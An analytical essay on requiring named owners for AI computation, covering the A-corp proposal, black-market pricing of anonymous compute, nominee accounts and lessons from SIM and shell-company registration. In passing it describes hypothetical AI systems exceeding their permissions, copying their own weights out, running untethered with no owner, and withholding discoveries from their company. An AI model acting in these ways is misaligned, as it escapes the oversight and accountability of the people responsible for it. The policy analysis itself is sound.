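# Black markets for anonymous compute and the feasibility of preventing unowned AI computation

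## What owner-bound and unowned computation mean

Owner-bound compute is computing power that may legally be used only if an identified person or organisation is responsible for it. No country is known to require this of AI systems, but *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) argues that the law should eventually require AI agents acting in public to do so through a registered entity with a human owner. An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools, such as a browser, a payment account or a code editor, that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. If every AI computation had to have a named owner, anyone harmed by an agent would have somebody to sue, at least on paper. But the rule would also give people who want to stay anonymous a reason to get their computing elsewhere. Whether the rule is worth having depends largely on how much computing would move,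 and how far identity checks or hardware changes could limit that.

### Chips, rented servers and models

"Compute" means processing power. Most AI compute comes from *AI chips*, processors that carry out a very large number of simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit), which descends from the chips that draw images in video games. Analysts measure a mixed stock of chips by the number of H100s (an Nvidia GPU on sale since 2022) that would supply the same compute.

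Such a chip can be bought or rented. A purchased chip, which costs tens of thousands of dollars in the case of an H100, will work for years wherever it has electricity and cooling, even if the seller loses track of it. A rented chip stays in a data centre. The renter logs in remotely and pays a *cloud provider* by the hour, and the provider can cut off access at any moment. Regulators can therefore reach all of a provider's customers at once through the provider, but they have to catch each purchased chip at the point of sale or track it down afterwards.

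A model is essentially a large file of numbers, called its *weights*. Training adjusts these numbers by passing enormous quantities of text or other data through the model, which for a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Running a model uses the weights to produce answers without changing them, and it takes far less computing power. A small model runs on a laptop, and a large one runs on a server or a few of them. Some developers publish their weights, and anyone who downloads a copy can run the model without training it or asking permission. Most of the difficulty with unowned computation lies in running models, because an agent can run in secret on perhaps one machine, whereas training a leading model in secret would require hiding a data centre.

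### The chip, the customer and the agent

A mandate could require identification at three points. A *registry* would record who owns each chip, as a vehicle register does for cars. A *know-your-customer (KYC) check* would require compute providers to verify a customer's identity before serving them. A *certificate* would accompany the workload as a digital credential, which the agent would present whenever it acted and which could be traced to the person or organisation behind it.

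Suppose a leasing company buys a server with eight AI chips and places it with a cloud provider. The provider rents the server for a month to a small software firm. The firm uses it to run a bargaining agent for a client, a furniture importer, and the agent sends a supplier thousands of threatening messages. The chip registry identifies the leasing company, the provider's identity check identifies the software firm, and the agent's certificate identifies the importer. All three records are accurate, but perhaps nobody at any of the three businesses knew about the messages. Even with full records, a court would know whom it could question but not who ought to pay.

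*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026), a theoretical paper on AI assistants, distinguishes an agent's *owner* from its *principal*. The owner keeps the agent running, directly or through an operator, and can shut it down. The principal is the party on whose behalf the agent acts. A principal who withdraws the agent's mandate ends its authority but does not stop it from running. Different parties often hold these two powers, as when a vendor operates an agent for a customer. The furniture importer could dismiss the agent, but somebody at the software firm or the cloud provider would have to shut it down.

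Many agents add one more party, because their code runs on an ordinary server and sends each step to a model hosted by a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) describes how the victim sees the harmful behaviour, the model vendor sees an account and a log of requests, and the operator controls everything in between, with no standard mechanism connecting the three. Its example is the 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face detected and contained an autonomous attack, while OpenAI separately noticed something odd in an evaluation it was running. The attack traffic did not identify OpenAI, and the link became clear only when the two investigations met.

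Chocron and colleagues propose a remedy that needs no advance registration. An authorised investigator places distinctive content where the agent will read it, notes the time, and asks the vendor to search a narrow window of its logs for that content. They grant that ordinary detective work is "sufficient for individual incidents" but argue that it cannot keep pace with the number of incidents that agents will cause. Where a vendor keeps logs, their method weakens the case for a universal mandate, because investigators can trace the account after the event. But it does not cover an operator who runs the model on machines he controls, because no vendor has logs to search. An investigator would then have to rely on records of chips and customers.

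### Four ways to lose the owner

*Unowned AI computation* is AI work for which nobody can identify a legally answerable owner, although the chips it runs on nearly always belong to someone.

Most obviously, the owner may hide. A fraudster rents a server through a company whose registered director is a *nominee*, someone who lends their name for a fee, and runs an agent that conducts romance scams with hundreds of people at once. The fraudster knows what the agent is doing and has paid to stay off the record. Milder versions of this motive are common. Arbel and colleagues observe that anyone who risks liability for an AI's actions would prefer those actions to be hard to trace, even without any bad intent.

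If someone steals the password to a research laboratory's cloud account and runs a model on it, the provider's records lead an investigator to the victim of the theft. The provider did check its customer, and it correctly identified the laboratory as the account holder.

Computation can also become unowned without anyone doing anything wrong. Suppose a retired engineer pays for a server two years ahead and sets up an agent on it to trade small sums. He dies in the third month, and his heirs have never heard of the agent. A company that closes down and forgets a test system creates the same problem on a larger scale. A certificate would keep naming the dead man or the dissolved company until someone required the owner to reconfirm it.

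Finally, a person may deliberately release an agent with nobody in charge by starting it on published weights, giving it some money and a general instruction, and destroying the passwords. Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, calls such an agent *untethered*, meaning that "the only thing we can point at is the agent itself". Pearson says there are already ways for an agent to become untethered. Whether it could keep paying for its own server is a separate and harder question.

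Dias Ferreira would not accept that the released agent is ownerless. He holds that an agent without a principal still has an owner, who is responsible for it. In this example, his reasoning points towards the hosting company, which may not know what it is hosting but can shut it down. In *Operation Chokepoint for AI Agents*, Broughel reaches a similar conclusion by considering enforcement, arguing that when there is no owner to fine and the agent cannot be jailed, the intermediary may be the only party the law can reach. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, explores another option from property law, which is to assign untraceable AI systems to a new owner.

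The four cases call for different measures. Stricter identity checks make hiding more expensive but do little about accounts stolen from genuine holders. Regular renewal would reveal that an owner had died but would barely hinder a well-organised nominee.

### The algorithmic corporation

The fullest proposal for attaching names to AI activity comes from Arbel and colleagues, two law professors and a philosopher. They begin by imagining a householder in 2030 who lets an AI assistant speed up the home internet connection. The assistant starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's model and sends out a group of cheap open-source agents. Three months later the FBI calls because one of the AIs involved used a defence contractor's network without permission. By then the cheap agents no longer exist, and nobody claims the agent named in the log.

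The proposal identifies two problems, *thin identity* and *thick identity*. Thin identity means connecting an AI's action to a human principal, as a bank's identity check connects a payment to a person. Werbach, in *Agents, Inc*, describes a similar but broader need: before law can work on agents, it needs ways to identify responsible actors, trace causes, attribute authority and ensure that money is available. Thick identity is more ambitious and means sorting AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that a penalty falls on the agent that did the harm. The proposal gives the example of identical twins who commit offences, where one of them always gets the blame. If the other does not care about her sister, no punishment will deter her.

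Holding only the human owner liable is not enough. Some owners will be abroad, dead or without money, and even a careful, solvent owner cannot foresee everything an agent will do. Watching its every decision would cancel out what the agent saves. Employment law handles the same problem by holding the employee liable as well as the employer in suitable cases, and Arbel and colleagues want an equivalent for AI.

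They propose the "algorithmic corporation", or *A-corp*, a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, sue and be sued in its own name. Its founders would have to disclose who owns it, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was publicly recorded. Like other shareholders, owners would normally risk only their stake, but courts could reach their other assets if, for example, the company was a cover for fraud.

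A digital certificate links the company to what its agents do. The A-corp signs messages with a private key, which is a secret number, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. The human owner gives the private key to an AI manager, which can issue narrower permissions to other systems. For example, one copy may inspect network settings but not change them, and another may spend up to $100. A bank or a shop checks that the signature is valid and that the permission covers the action, without needing to know how many AI systems are involved or which company made them. Anything that carries the A-corp's signature counts as the A-corp's act, even if a subordinate agent exceeded its instructions. An investigator can trace the signature back to the permission, the A-corp's key, and finally the company and its owner.

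For thick identity, the proposal relies on economics. Arbel and colleagues' *resource constraint thesis* holds that an agent needs resources to pursue any goal, and compute above all, because it can't run without it. A legal system that can confiscate an A-corp's compute and money can therefore influence the agents inside it, even if those agents fear nothing and want nothing in the human sense. An AI manager that gives broad permissions to a system with different goals risks losing the A-corp's assets to misuse or legal damages, so prudent managers will share control only with systems whose goals match their own. A-corps with imprudent managers will run out of money and stop operating.

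The same reasoning applies to a model that copies its weights out of its developer's systems. The copy does nothing until someone runs it, and without an A-corp it is "unbanked". Contracts with A-corps give sellers of computing legal protection that deals with the copy would not, so the copy should have trouble buying it.

None of this has been tested. To support its premise that AI systems respond to legal incentives, the paper cites general evidence of goal-directed behaviour and an online simulation that its authors built. Pearson cites Shruti Rajagopalan of the Mercatus Center for the opposing view that only humans respond to legal incentives. I think the economics of the compute market are a weaker point than this premise.

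Legal protection matters most to a seller who extends credit or waits for performance. A seller who takes payment in advance and delivers compute by the hour risks very little, so commercial pressure on an agent is weakest when it buys compute, the purchase that should constrain it.

### Registries, mandates and evasion

In addition to commercial pressure, Arbel and colleagues propose a public registry in Part III of their paper. It would list each A-corp, its owner and its public keys, so that a counterparty could check a credential in a fraction of a second. Web browsers already verify sites in a similar way billions of times a day. The registry could also publish limits, such as a $10,000 cap on what a given agent may commit its company to.

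Companies would have some reason to join such a registry voluntarily, but the paper gives four reasons why too few would. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never chose to deal with it and had no chance to ask for credentials. Some agents will present false credentials. Some counterparties, such as money launderers and buyers of illegal goods, prefer that nobody be identifiable. Others mean no harm but would rather not check credentials, because checking costs money and drives away business.

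The paper therefore calls for a mandate requiring agents that take economically significant actions to hold and present a valid registration, and requiring businesses to verify it. Penalties might include joint liability for a business that fails to check, exclusion from the financial system for unregistered agents, and criminal charges for forged credentials. The other party would not ordinarily see the owner's name, but an investigator could obtain it by legal process. A lighter version would cover only fields such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure.

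The paper expects evasion and prescribes penalties for it, but doesn't estimate how much would occur. It responds to the concern that algorithmic companies will move to the most permissive country by arguing that rules at chokepoints, such as access to American markets and to compute, can reduce the problem. It also promises a response about criminals who switch identities, but doesn't give one in its section on objections, which covers anthropomorphism, AIs that turn on their owners late, and the concentration of wealth.

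A larger gap is that the mandate would put no new identification duties on humans transacting in their own capacity. A person could therefore rent a server as an ordinary customer, under whatever checks the provider makes, and run an unregistered agent on it. Every honest business would refuse to deal with the agent, but the computation would continue. Binding compute to an owner, rather than only binding an agent's transactions, would require duties on chip sellers and cloud providers that the A-corp proposal does not spell out.

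### What current law covers

Existing rules and proposals cover parts of this chain. American banks must identify their customers, and proposals to track chips would cover the hardware. California's SB 53 requires large developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but Arbel and colleagues point out that it does not settle how to attribute an evasion when one model runs as millions of copies. Company law often requires less information than a chain of ownership would need. Delaware and Wyoming, for example, both let founders form a limited liability company without stating who owns it.

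No general mandate to tie AI computation to an owner appears to exist. *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), the same three scholars' summary of the A-corp proposal on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, notes that the registry, compulsory registration in high-stakes fields and some of the identity checks would need new legislation. Argentina may provide the nearest thing to a test. On 29 May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "Automated Companies" run entirely by AI agents. Such a company would have to declare its automation in its charter and include the word "Automatizada" in its name, and it would be liable with its assets for harm its agents cause. According to the summary, the bill does not provide for keys, a registry of agents or disclosure of the real owners, so a victim would still have to work out which company's agents caused the harm.

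## Why a mandate would create an illegal market, and what would limit it

No country has a full ownership mandate, so the prediction that one would lead some users to illegal suppliers comes from economic reasoning rather than observation. It assumes that some users value anonymity enough to pay for it, that a mandate would stop lawful suppliers from selling it to them, and that unlawful suppliers could sell it at a price they would accept. Each assumption probably holds for some users, but all three hold together for far fewer people than dislike giving their name.

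### Who wants anonymous compute

Most business customers have no use for anonymous compute, because they want invoices, technical support and an enforceable contract, all of which require a name. Some people would pay for anonymity to evade the police after committing fraud, to avoid being sued when their agents cause trouble, or to hide income from the tax office. But a journalist may want to search leaked files with a model without leaving a record that she rented a server that week. An exile may fear that his former government will obtain the customer list, and a drug company may worry that its cloud provider will infer a research programme from the size of its orders.

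Some of this lawful demand is for confidentiality, which a customer can have without anonymity. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that some cloud companies already sell "confidential compute", designed so that the provider cannot look at the customer's data. A drug company with that protection may not mind giving its name. The protection does less for the journalist and the exile, because they need to hide that they rented compute at all.

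### What a mandate would take off the market

Shruti Rajagopalan's proposal shows how thorough a mandate could be. Her abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), describes six layers: registration, identification, verification, financial responsibility, traceability over the agent's life, and suspension. She takes them from the rules for aircraft, ships, drones, driverless cars and lorries. She wants them because five liability doctrines fail when an agent has no identifiable developer or deployer to hold responsible. Making the agent a legal person would not help, because it would still have no assets, no representative and no off switch.

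Pearson, who wrote the essay on untethered agents with the economist Tyler Cowen, quotes Rajagopalan's comparison with maritime law. Under that law, a ship without a flag is presumed unlawful, and compliant providers could likewise refuse unregistered agents. Rajagopalan expects the cost of operating outside the lawful system to rise with each provider that complies. It should, up to a point, but each provider that complies also leaves less competition among those that don't, who can then charge more, and the higher prices will attract new sellers.

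People would also still have legal ways to avoid the mandate. Cowen and Pearson acknowledge that small providers incorporated abroad weaken the checkpoint, and that it misses anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware. Neither requires an illegal purchase, so a mandate with many gaps might produce hardly any black market, and closing the gaps would make the black market grow. The size of the black market is therefore a poor measure of how much computing escapes the rule.

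### What an illegal chip-hour would cost

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, work out the price that sellers of a banned product have to charge. Let *c* be the cost of supplying one unit legally and *A* the extra cost of avoiding detection, which includes doing without courts and using less efficient methods. Let *p* be the chance that the authorities catch the seller and confiscate the goods, and *F* the penalty per unit. Competing sellers must recover all of this from the units that get through:

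price = (*c* + *A* + *pF*) / (1 − *p*)

Suppose, for illustration, that an hour on one AI chip costs $2 legally, that avoidance adds 40 cents, that sellers lose one unit in ten, and that the penalty is $3 for each unit lost. The illegal price is then ($2.00 + $0.40 + $0.30) / 0.9, or $3.00, which is 50% above the legal price.

The formula suits a shipment of drugs, which a dealer sells once, but a chip earns money for thousands of hours before anyone finds it. If the police seized one in ten illegal chips each year, and each chip cost $25,000 and ran for 8,000 hours a year, the lost hardware would add only about 31 cents to the cost of an hour. Seizure would be much more likely at a large site with a visible power supply, so illegal sellers would probably keep to small sites, which are adequate for running models but not for training the largest ones.

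It is uncertain how much enforcement could raise the price of illegal compute. For drugs, the effect depends on how effective the policing is and how well suppliers adapt, according to the National Research Council's *Understanding the Demand for Illegal Drugs* (2010). Arresting street dealers, for example, raises costs because drug organisations have to pay their dealers more for the risk. A seller of compute delivers over a network and needs almost no such staff. *Does tougher enforcement make drugs more expensive?* (Pollack and Reuter, 2014) found that prohibition itself raises drug prices far above legal levels, but found little evidence that a greater risk of arrest, prison or seizure raises them further. The studies it reviewed were few and had serious measurement problems. If compute followed the same pattern, most of the price premium would come from the ban itself, and heavier policing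 would add little.

A higher price can also increase an illegal industry's revenue even as it reduces the quantity sold. Becker and colleagues cite evidence that the price elasticity of demand for drugs is about −0.5, meaning that a 1% rise in price reduces consumption by about 0.5%. If that elasticity held throughout a 50% price rise, the quantity sold would fall by about 18%, but buyers would spend about 22% more in total.

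Demand for anonymous compute is probably more price-sensitive than that, because buyers could still switch to named compute at $2, whereas drug users have no registered version to switch to. With an elasticity of −2, the same price rise would reduce the quantity sold by 56% and total spending by a third. Users with a mild preference for privacy would leave first and fraudsters last, so criminals would make up a larger share of the illegal market than they do of today's lawful anonymous market.

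### When a user would switch

A user gains by moving to an illegal supplier when

value of anonymity > price premium + expected loss from fraud or seizure + expected penalty.

Again using assumed figures, a buyer of 1,000 chip-hours might pay $2,000 legally or $3,000 illegally, a premium of $1,000. A 10% chance of losing the $3,000 because the seller disappears or the police seize the machine adds an expected loss of $300. A 1% chance of a $50,000 fine adds another $500. The illegal purchase is therefore worthwhile only if the buyer values anonymity at more than $1,800, nearly the full legal price of the compute.

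The result changes a good deal with the buyer. The table keeps the same assumptions, except that no court can fine the state-backed laboratory.

| Buyer | Chip-hours | Premium | Expected loss | Expected penalty | Anonymity must be worth over | Per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist | 20 | $20 | $6 | $500 | $526 | $26.30 |
| Criminal group | 1,000 | $1,000 | $300 | $500 | $1,800 | $1.80 |
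| State-backed laboratory | 10 million | $10 million | $3 million | none | $13 million | $1.30 |

The hobbyist faces by far the highest cost per hour, almost all of it from the fine. Few people would value privacy at $526 on a $40 purchase. But the threshold is that high only if the hobbyist believes the risk of a fine is 1%. If he thinks it is one in ten thousand, the expected penalty falls to $5 and the threshold to $31. To keep the risk believable, the authorities would have to prosecute some small users who had harmed nobody.

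Anonymity is worth as much to the criminal group as the expected punishment it avoids for the main crime. Suppose renting in its own name would raise the group's chance of conviction by five percentage points, and a conviction would cost it $200,000. Anonymity is then worth $10,000, and the group would buy illegally at any price up to about $10.45 an hour, more than five times the lawful rate. The drug evidence gives no reason to think policing could push the price that high.

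Export rules may prevent the state-backed laboratory from buying named compute. Its alternative to anonymous compute would then be to go without, so it would pay up to the full value of the project. It would have difficulty finding a seller, because it needs ten million chip-hours, or more than 1,100 chips running for a year, and small illegal sites could not provide that. Such a laboratory would do better to acquire smuggled chips of its own.

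### Buying a name instead of a machine

A user who wants to stay hidden may need only somebody else's name, rather than the illegal machine assumed so far. Suppose a nominee charges $200 to open an account with an ordinary cloud provider. The user pays the lawful price of $2 an hour, so there is no premium. A 5% chance that the provider discovers the arrangement and keeps the $2,000 prepayment adds $100, and the expected fine is $500 as before. The total is $800, against $1,800 for the illegal machine. The gap widens with volume, because the premium on 10,000 illegal hours would be $10,000 while the nominee might still charge $200. A bigger account would, however, attract closer checks.

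If that comparison is roughly right, the black market would mainly sell the use of names. The computing would run on registered chips in lawful data centres, so raids on hidden server rooms would find little and official figures would show high compliance.

Nominees do give investigators more to work with than illegal machines would, because the provider has logs and can close the account, and the nominee may talk. Disguising the work can also be expensive. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on cloud providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, observes that customers who try to hide AI training from a provider lose efficiency, and lose more the harder they try. If the disguise meant buying 300 extra hours, it would add $600 and bring the nominee route to $1,400, which would still make it the cheaper route.

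The victim of a harmful agent gains less. Cowen and Pearson imagine an agent that pays a human front-man to open its bank account. They expect the front-man to have little money, so anyone who sues him would recover almost nothing, and barring poorer people from holding accounts would be undesirable. Requiring every registered owner to post a deposit would help, because the hidden user would have to supply the money and risk losing it. But deposits burden honest users too, and Cowen and Pearson warn that capital requirements work like a tax that can drive activity elsewhere. In the example, with the same 5% risk of discovery and no costly disguise, a $20,000 deposit would add $1,000 to the expected cost of the nominee route, making it as expensive as the illegal machine. A larger deposit would send the remaining buyers to the illegal machines.

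Broughel replies that these problems are not unique to AI. People use forged documents and shell companies to get past banks' identity checks, and nobody treats that as a reason to abolish the checks. He would judge a rule by whether it improves behaviour at the margin. By that standard, a mandate could succeed even if every serious criminal evaded it, as long as it made enough careless or mildly dishonest owners more careful. That gain would still have to justify the burden on everyone who complies.

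### The privacy objection

Counts of illegal compute leave out part of that burden. Suppose the journalist would pay at most $1,500 to keep her name off the record. This is below the $1,800 threshold, so she does not turn to an illegal seller. She either gives her name or abandons the work, losing something worth up to $1,500 to her although she threatened nobody. Stronger enforcement raises the threshold and so puts more lawful users in her position.

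*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* partly answers privacy concerns about identity checks by arguing that its scheme would need no access to a customer's code or data, since the provider already knows how much compute the customer has ordered. That would keep the customer's work private, but not their identity. The paper also predicts a backlash against any requirement that significantly reduces privacy, and cites the 2016 dispute between the FBI and Apple as a sign of how strongly people feel.

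The objection becomes more serious as AI becomes an ordinary tool for writing and research, because a government that can withhold registration can keep a critic from using it. Noema's *We Need A Way To Prove Personhood Online* accepts that the web will need a way to verify that a person is accountable for an agent, but describes such systems as "constitutional infrastructure" because they will shape who can speak and transact.

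Chokepoints have been misused in American banking. Broughel describes Operation Choke Point, a Justice Department campaign that began in 2013, in which officials pressed banks to stop serving legal businesses that the administration disliked, such as payday lenders and gun sellers. The department ended the campaign in 2017, conceding that it was hurting legitimate firms. Broughel defends chokepoints in principle if the rule is set openly in law and targets conduct that nobody defends. A mandate covering all compute could meet the first condition but would fail the second, because many people defend anonymous computing itself.

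Narrower rules would protect some of these users. The confidential registry that Arbel and colleagues propose would satisfy the drug company and perhaps the journalist, but not an exile who distrusts the courts that could open it. Exempting small purchases would protect all hobbyists and most journalists, but it would also exempt most harmful agents, since an agent can run on a single machine.

Becker and colleagues show that a tax on legal sales can reduce consumption more than an optimally enforced ban, even when some producers operate illegally to avoid the tax. For compute, the state could allow anonymous hours to be sold legally with a surcharge. With a $1 surcharge, a legal anonymous hour would cost $3, the same as an illegal one, but would carry no fine and less risk of fraud. Illegal sellers would have to cut their price or lose most of their customers. The revenue could compensate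 victims of agents that nobody could trace. But the state would give up learning who the owners were, which is the purpose of the mandate.

### Untaxed AI and ownership by capture

Tax gives even law-abiding people a reason to disown an AI. In a 2023 Bloomberg column, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives as *The Taxman Will Eventually Come for AI Too* (2023), Cowen argued that if AI agents worked tax-free, an owner could program one to do what he wanted, renounce ownership and keep using its services. He could also deduct its cost as a business expense. Less crudely, he could sell the agent to a shell corporation. Cowen noted that the problem grows as AI becomes more obedient, because an agent that reliably does what its former owner wants is as useful to him as one he owns. He considered taxing the agents' labour and taxing people on the benefits they receive from them, but doubted that the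 American tax authority could find and value those benefits.

Fagan argues that untraceable programs could take business from traceable ones. If nobody can trace the owner of a program that prepares simple tax returns, its income is hard to tax, and it can undercut an identical program whose owner pays tax. The traceable program then loses business if customers don't care which one they use. The tax saved adds to the value of anonymity, so a mandate that made tax collection more effective would also increase the reward for escaping it.

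Cowen thought that AI systems created by other AI systems might have no owner. Fagan disagrees and applies two old rules of property law. Under *accession*, a new thing belongs to the owner of whatever it is most closely connected with, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. In Fagan's example, a company builds an AI that looks for gaps between existing patents. The AI withholds some of its discoveries from the company and sets up a business (which current law would probably not permit) to sell medical software based on them. Fagan would give the business to the company, because the company would invest less in such tools if it could not collect what they earned.

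When nobody can trace the AI to its creator, connection can't identify an owner, so Fagan turns to *first possession*, or ownership by capture, the rule for wild animals. Whoever takes control of the AI becomes its owner and takes on the taxes and liability. The rule is simple and quick to apply, though people may waste effort competing to capture the same AI.

Which rule applies depends largely on where the software is. If the AI is on a private server used by only one firm, Fagan would assign it to that firm, since it very probably came from there. On a public cloud such as Amazon's, he prefers capture, which would give possession to the first party to gain decrypted access. Amazon did nothing to attract the AI beyond offering its ordinary service, does not control it, and has no more reason than anyone else to improve it. Allowing capture would require changing current laws against breaking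 into accounts. Fagan modifies the rule for malicious software. The owner of a private server should be responsible for the software because the owner can always switch it off, even if it is encrypted, but a cloud host should be responsible only if it can easily isolate or delete the program.

Where capturing an AI would cost more than the AI is worth, Fagan proposes that governments or charities pay bounties. He would not simply make the state the owner, because its legal title would have no practical effect until somebody secured the AI, and a state without rivals would have little reason to hurry.

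### Would a bounty catch an owner who is hiding?

Bounties suit an abandoned agent. If its owner has died or forgotten it, nobody resists the capture or starts a replacement, so one payment is enough. Bounties for AI appear to be untested, but Fagan's version has obvious weaknesses against an owner who is alive and hiding. The analogy with wild animals fails because software can be copied, so a hunter who captures an agent may have only one copy of a file that its owner can run again elsewhere the same day.

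The hidden owner is also best placed to win the reward, because decrypted access decides who has captured the AI and he already holds the key. He could send a nominee to collect the reward and obtain clean legal title to an agent that had previously been untraceable. A dishonest hunter could even release agents in order to capture them. Other hunters would have a legal right to break into accounts that looked ownerless, and they would sometimes break into the journalist's account.

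Capture would still make hiding more expensive. If bounty hunters raised the buyer's risk of losing his $3,000 from 10% to 30%, the expected loss would rise from $300 to $900 and the threshold from $1,800 to $2,400. That might discourage someone who was hiding only to save tax, but not the criminal group that valued anonymity at $10,000.

A reward for naming the owner would be better targeted than one for seizing the code. The people who can identify a hidden owner are mostly those he has paid, such as the nominee, the seller or an employee. A nominee who was paid $200 for the use of his name might identify his client for $5,000, especially with immunity from the fine. Clients who foresaw this would pay nominees more, or hire them through intermediaries to stay anonymous.

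## What happened when phones, companies and bank accounts had to have named owners

Governments already require prepaid phone cards, companies and bank accounts to have named owners, and the results suggest roughly what a similar rule for compute would do. The evidence is much better for companies and banks than for phones. Researchers tested the company and bank rules by sending thousands of emails posing as customers and recording what sellers asked of them, while claims about phone cards rest mostly on the judgement of organisations with a stake in the rules.

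### Prepaid phone cards

A SIM card connects a phone to a network under a number. Prepaid cards need no contract, so a shop can sell one to a stranger for cash unless the law forbids it. GSMA's *Mandatory ‘real name’ registration by prepaid SIM card users*, an undated and probably old briefing from the mobile operators' trade association, lists around 90 countries that require buyers to prove who they are. Governments mainly hope that linking every number to a name will help police catch more criminals.

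Mexico introduced mandatory SIM registration in 2009 and repealed it three years later. An assessment had concluded that the rule did not help to prevent, investigate or prosecute the crimes it targeted, according to a GSMA account quoted in Statewatch's *UK history repeats itself with calls to introduce mandatory SIM registration*. This is weak evidence, because a before-and-after comparison within one country cannot show what would have happened to crime without the rule.

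GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIM cards* (2016) reports no empirical evidence that registration directly reduces crime. GSMA represents mobile operators, which have to carry out the registration, so it has a reason to oppose the requirement. Campaigners who make the same point often rely on GSMA; Privacy International's *SIM card registration*, for example, cites the 2016 report. But sources with less at stake agree. *Missed connections*, a law-journal article, describes the evidence of benefit as largely anecdotal and adds that some case studies point the other way. ENACT (2020), a research programme on organised crime in Africa, found no evidence that registration helps law enforcement or counter-terrorism. Newer studies could change this picture, and the lack of evidence doesn't prove that registration has no effect, since a register might help detectives in particular cases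 without noticeably changing the crime rate.

Criminals can easily get round SIM registration by asking somebody else to buy the card, as Statewatch points out. GSMA's *Mandatory registration of prepaid SIMs* warns that registration may create an underground market in stolen or fraudulently registered cards, whose customers would include ordinary people who want to stay anonymous. GSMA presents this market as a risk and does not measure it, so its size is uncertain. Entering the trade would be cheap, because a seller who loses one card loses very little.

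Some of the demand for nominees would come from people who cannot comply with a registration rule. TeleGeography's *Liberty vs Security* cites a GSMA estimate that around a billion people may have no formal identification, a particular problem for women and girls. Even if they have nothing to hide, people without papers have to register under someone else's name or do without a phone.

### Paper and biometric registration

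Where registration depends on a paper document, people may be able to evade it with a forged or borrowed one. TeleGeography counted more than a dozen countries that also require biometric data, such as a photograph or fingerprints. The number seems to be growing. Comparitech's *Which governments impose SIM-card registration laws to collect data on their citizens?*, a survey by a consumer-technology site, lists Argentina, Eswatini, India, Laos and Mauritania among those that recently introduced or strengthened biometric checks. Mauritius, however, withdrew its 2023 registration rules in December 2024, and operators had to delete the photographs they had stored.

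Biometrics should make it harder to register a SIM card under an invented name or with stolen papers, at least where the operator can check a fingerprint against a reliable national database. They don't stop a willing stand-in from registering with his own fingerprint. They also identify only the person who was in the shop on the day of the sale. In Tanzania, which adopted biometric registration, ENACT found that the law did not provide for cancelling a SIM card as soon as the state issued a death certificate, so a criminal could keep using a dead person's registration.

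ENACT accepts that biometric data may help in monitoring mobile-money payments, but it found no evidence that crime fell. It remains unclear whether fingerprint registration reduces crime more than paper registration does.

### Shopping for an anonymous company

*Global Shell Games* reports a randomised experiment that Findley, Nielson and Sharman carried out around 2010 and 2011 on *shell companies*, which have no real business of their own but can own property and hold bank accounts. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and takes hours or days to set up. The standards of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that writes anti-money-laundering rules, require that the authorities be able to find a company's *beneficial owner*, the person really in control. Few company registries held that information at the time, so the standard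 relied on the firms that sell companies to ask their customers for identification.

The three political scientists invented 21 consultants and sent more than 7,400 emails in their names to 3,773 incorporation firms in 182 countries. They asked each firm what a company would cost and which identity documents it required. In the baseline email, the customer came from a country with little corruption, such as Norway or New Zealand. Other emails gave the customer a more suspicious profile or added a sentence about the rules, penalties or money. Because they assigned the emails to firms at random, any large difference in the replies must come from the wording.

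Of the firms that replied, 22% required no identification. Altogether, 48% did not meet the international standard of requiring a certified copy of a photo identity document. The table shows the main results, excluding the separate American sample, as percentages of all emails of each type.

| Customer | No ID required | Some ID | Certified ID | Refused | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8.7 | 16.5 | 18.9 | 11.1 | 44.9 |
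| Corruption risk (government procurement, high-corruption country) | 8.9 | 14.0 | 15.2 | 8.4 | 53.6 |
| Terrorism-financing risk (Muslim charity, Saudi Arabia) | 5.4 | 11.1 | 15.3 | 10.1 | 58.1 |
| Mentions penalties | 7.6 | 19.3 | 15.9 | 7.6 | 49.6 |
| Offers extra payment | 6.0 | 17.6 | 14.2 | 12.3 | 49.9 |

Firms offered an anonymous company to the customer with obvious signs of corruption about as often as to the harmless one. They were warier of the customer who might be financing terrorism, though one firm offered that customer an anonymous company for an extra $25. Many firms never replied, which might have been a polite way of avoiding risk. To test this, Findley and colleagues sent the silent firms a bland message asking whether they were still in business, and more than nine in ten ignored that too.

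Reminding firms of the FATF standard made no measurable difference, and neither did mentioning its penalties. American firms did respond to mention of the Internal Revenue Service, their own tax authority, which cut anonymous offers from 11.1% of emails to 7.6%. This suggests that the threat has to come from an enforcer the seller already fears. Offering extra payment had mixed results, although the report's summary presents it as a successful bribe. Fewer firms demanded certified documents, but fewer also offered complete anonymity, and the second drop was small enough to be chance.

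Surprisingly, anonymous companies were easiest to buy in rich countries. On average, a customer would have had to approach about 25 firms in tax havens to be offered one, 12 in developing countries and 8 in rich ones. In the American sample, 41.5% of the firms that replied asked for no documents, and only ten of 1,722 firms asked for certified ones.

*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017), a peer-reviewed analysis of 1,639 of the firms, confirms that tax havens did best. Among firms that replied, 36% in tax havens fell short of the full standard, compared with 51% in the OECD group of rich countries and 56% in developing countries. Developing countries' lead over rich ones in the first report therefore depends on counting only the firms that asked for nothing. Allred and colleagues had expected the havens to do well, because small jurisdictions that live off incorporation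 have much to lose from being on the FATF's blacklist. In the first report, several countries that license and regulate incorporation firms also had near-perfect records.

The experiment's most important limit is that it measured how easily a stranger could get an anonymous company, not how many criminals used one. The researchers also found firms mainly through internet searches, and firms that keep out of sight are probably less careful. Finally, the researchers stopped before buying anything, but in an earlier study Sharman pursued 45 firms to the point of sale, and none changed its requirements at the end.

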